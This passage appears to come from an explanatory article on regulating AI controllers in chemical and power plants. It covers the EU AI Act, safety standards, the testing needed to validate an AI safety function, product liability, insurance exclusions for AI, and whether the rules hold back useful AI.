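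The AI Act would probably add no requirements in this case, because the plant isn't on the infrastructure list and the AI optimises performance. The owner of a power station on the list would have to ask whether the AI's failure would endanger anyone. Under the draft guidelines, assessors should consider whether a backup system could prevent the harm, so an independent safety system is a good argument that the AI is not a safety component. But the Act doesn't specify how likely harm must be to count as a danger. In the earlier example, the reactor with AI and a working safety system would explode once in 10,000 years, and lawyers could disagree about whether such an AI "would endanger" people.

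Suppose the owner wants AI to replace the thermometer that cuts off the feed at 120 °C. The AI would look for the early pattern of a runaway reaction and act sooner, which could make it better than the thermometer, but this would be hard to prove. By the rule of thumb for trials without failures, showing that the AI misses no more than 1 runaway in 100 would take about 300 realistic tests without a miss (3 ÷ 0.01), and showing that it misses no more than 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000. Nobody can run that many tests on a real reactor, so the owner would have to rely mostly on simulation.

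| Rule | Status in December 2026 | AI that trims set points | AI that is the safety function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process-safety law | In force | Review the change and keep the risk tolerable | The same, with far stronger evidence |
| IEC 61508 and IEC 61511 | Standards that regulators use as benchmarks | Allowed if the safety system is independent | Very hard to justify above level 1 |
| EU AI Act | High-risk duties start in December 2027 and August 2028 | Usually exempt, unless its failure would endanger people | High-risk if the plant or product is on the list |
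| EU machinery regulation | Applies from 20 January 2027 | Few special duties if it has no safety function | Independent assessment if it is self-evolving |
| CISA guidance | Voluntary | Limit control without a person in the loop; keep a fallback | Language models almost certainly unsuitable |

The owner could instead keep the thermometer and add the AI as an extra way to stop the reactor. If the analyst claimed no reduction in risk for the AI, there would be much less to prove, because the reactor would be no worse protected than before if the AI missed a runaway. False alarms would still interrupt production. The AI could still have a safety function under European law even though the owner didn't rely on it.

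### Who is responsible, and who pays?

S&P Global asked utilities and oil and gas companies whom they hold responsible when autonomous AI produces an unintended outcome. The most common answer, at 36%, was the internal technical team that builds or deploys it. Another 26% primarily blamed the vendor, and 24% said technical and business teams share responsibility.

These answers describe internal practice, but a regulator would usually start with the company that operates the plant, whatever its executives think of the vendor. Blaming the technical team may overlook the people who made the decision, since the chief executive was the most common final decision-maker on autonomy in Yokogawa's 2021 survey. There may also be no vendor to blame, because internal development was the most common source of AI in S&P's survey, at 49%, ahead of custom systems from outside suppliers at 46%.

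#### Claims against the supplier

The EU's new product liability directive will soon make it easier for European victims to claim from the supplier. It applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026 and explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. If the technology is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult, a court can presume the defect or the causal link. Courts can also consider a product's ability to keep learning after it is sold.

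The directive protects people rather than businesses. If a defective AI controller caused an explosion, injured neighbours and the owners of damaged homes could claim from the controller's supplier. The owner of a $200 million plant couldn't use the directive to recover the cost of the plant, because it excludes property used only for business. The owner's claim would depend on the contract with the supplier, which may cap the supplier's liability at a small fraction of the loss.

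In the United States, product liability is mostly state law. Injured employees generally receive workers' compensation and can't sue their employer, but they may be able to sue the company that supplied the equipment. An AI supplier could therefore face a lawsuit even where the plant's owner doesn't.

#### What insurers exclude

Whether an owner's insurance covers the remaining loss depends on the policy wording. Verisk, which drafts standard policy language for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. One version removes general liability cover for bodily injury and property damage arising from generative AI, which it defines as a system that is trained on data and can create content or responses, such as text, images or code.

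That definition easily fits an LLM agent but fits a reinforcement-learning controller less well. If an LLM agent lowered a reactor's cooling too far and caused an explosion, the insurer might refuse to pay the neighbours' claims, but pay them if a reinforcement-learning controller had caused the same explosion. Because the exclusions are optional, two similar plants could also have different cover.

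Damage to the plant itself comes under property insurance, where older computer clauses may matter more. A model clause from the Lloyd's Market Association, LMA 5400, excludes losses from errors and failures in computer systems but restores cover for a resulting fire or explosion, unless a malicious or unauthorised act caused it. An AI's mistake could well count as such an error. The owner would then have cover if the mistake made a reactor explode, but not if it let the contents solidify and ruin the vessel. Losses without a fire or explosion are likely to be much more common.

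### Do the rules block useful AI?

In Siemens' 2025 survey, more than three in five energy executives agreed that regulation was holding back autonomous grids. The EU accepted part of this complaint when it amended the AI Act. It found that late standards and slow preparation by national authorities had made compliance more burdensome than expected, and that the old definition of a safety component could classify too many systems as high-risk.

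The objection is most persuasive when the AI would make a plant safer. A waterworks that adds AI to detect dangerous pressure may take on high-risk duties that it would avoid by keeping its old equipment unchanged. If the paperwork deters owners from adding the AI, people will avoid the risk of a faulty detector but go without any detector.

Regulators can reply that high-risk AI remains legal and that a careful supplier would carry out most of the duties anyway. A bad detector can also be worse than none, because someone who relies on it may stop checking the pressure in other ways. For AI that only trims set points, the rules require little beyond what an owner must do for any major plant change. The complaint is stronger for AI that would replace a safety system, because a supplier can spend years collecting evidence without knowing how much will satisfy a regulator.
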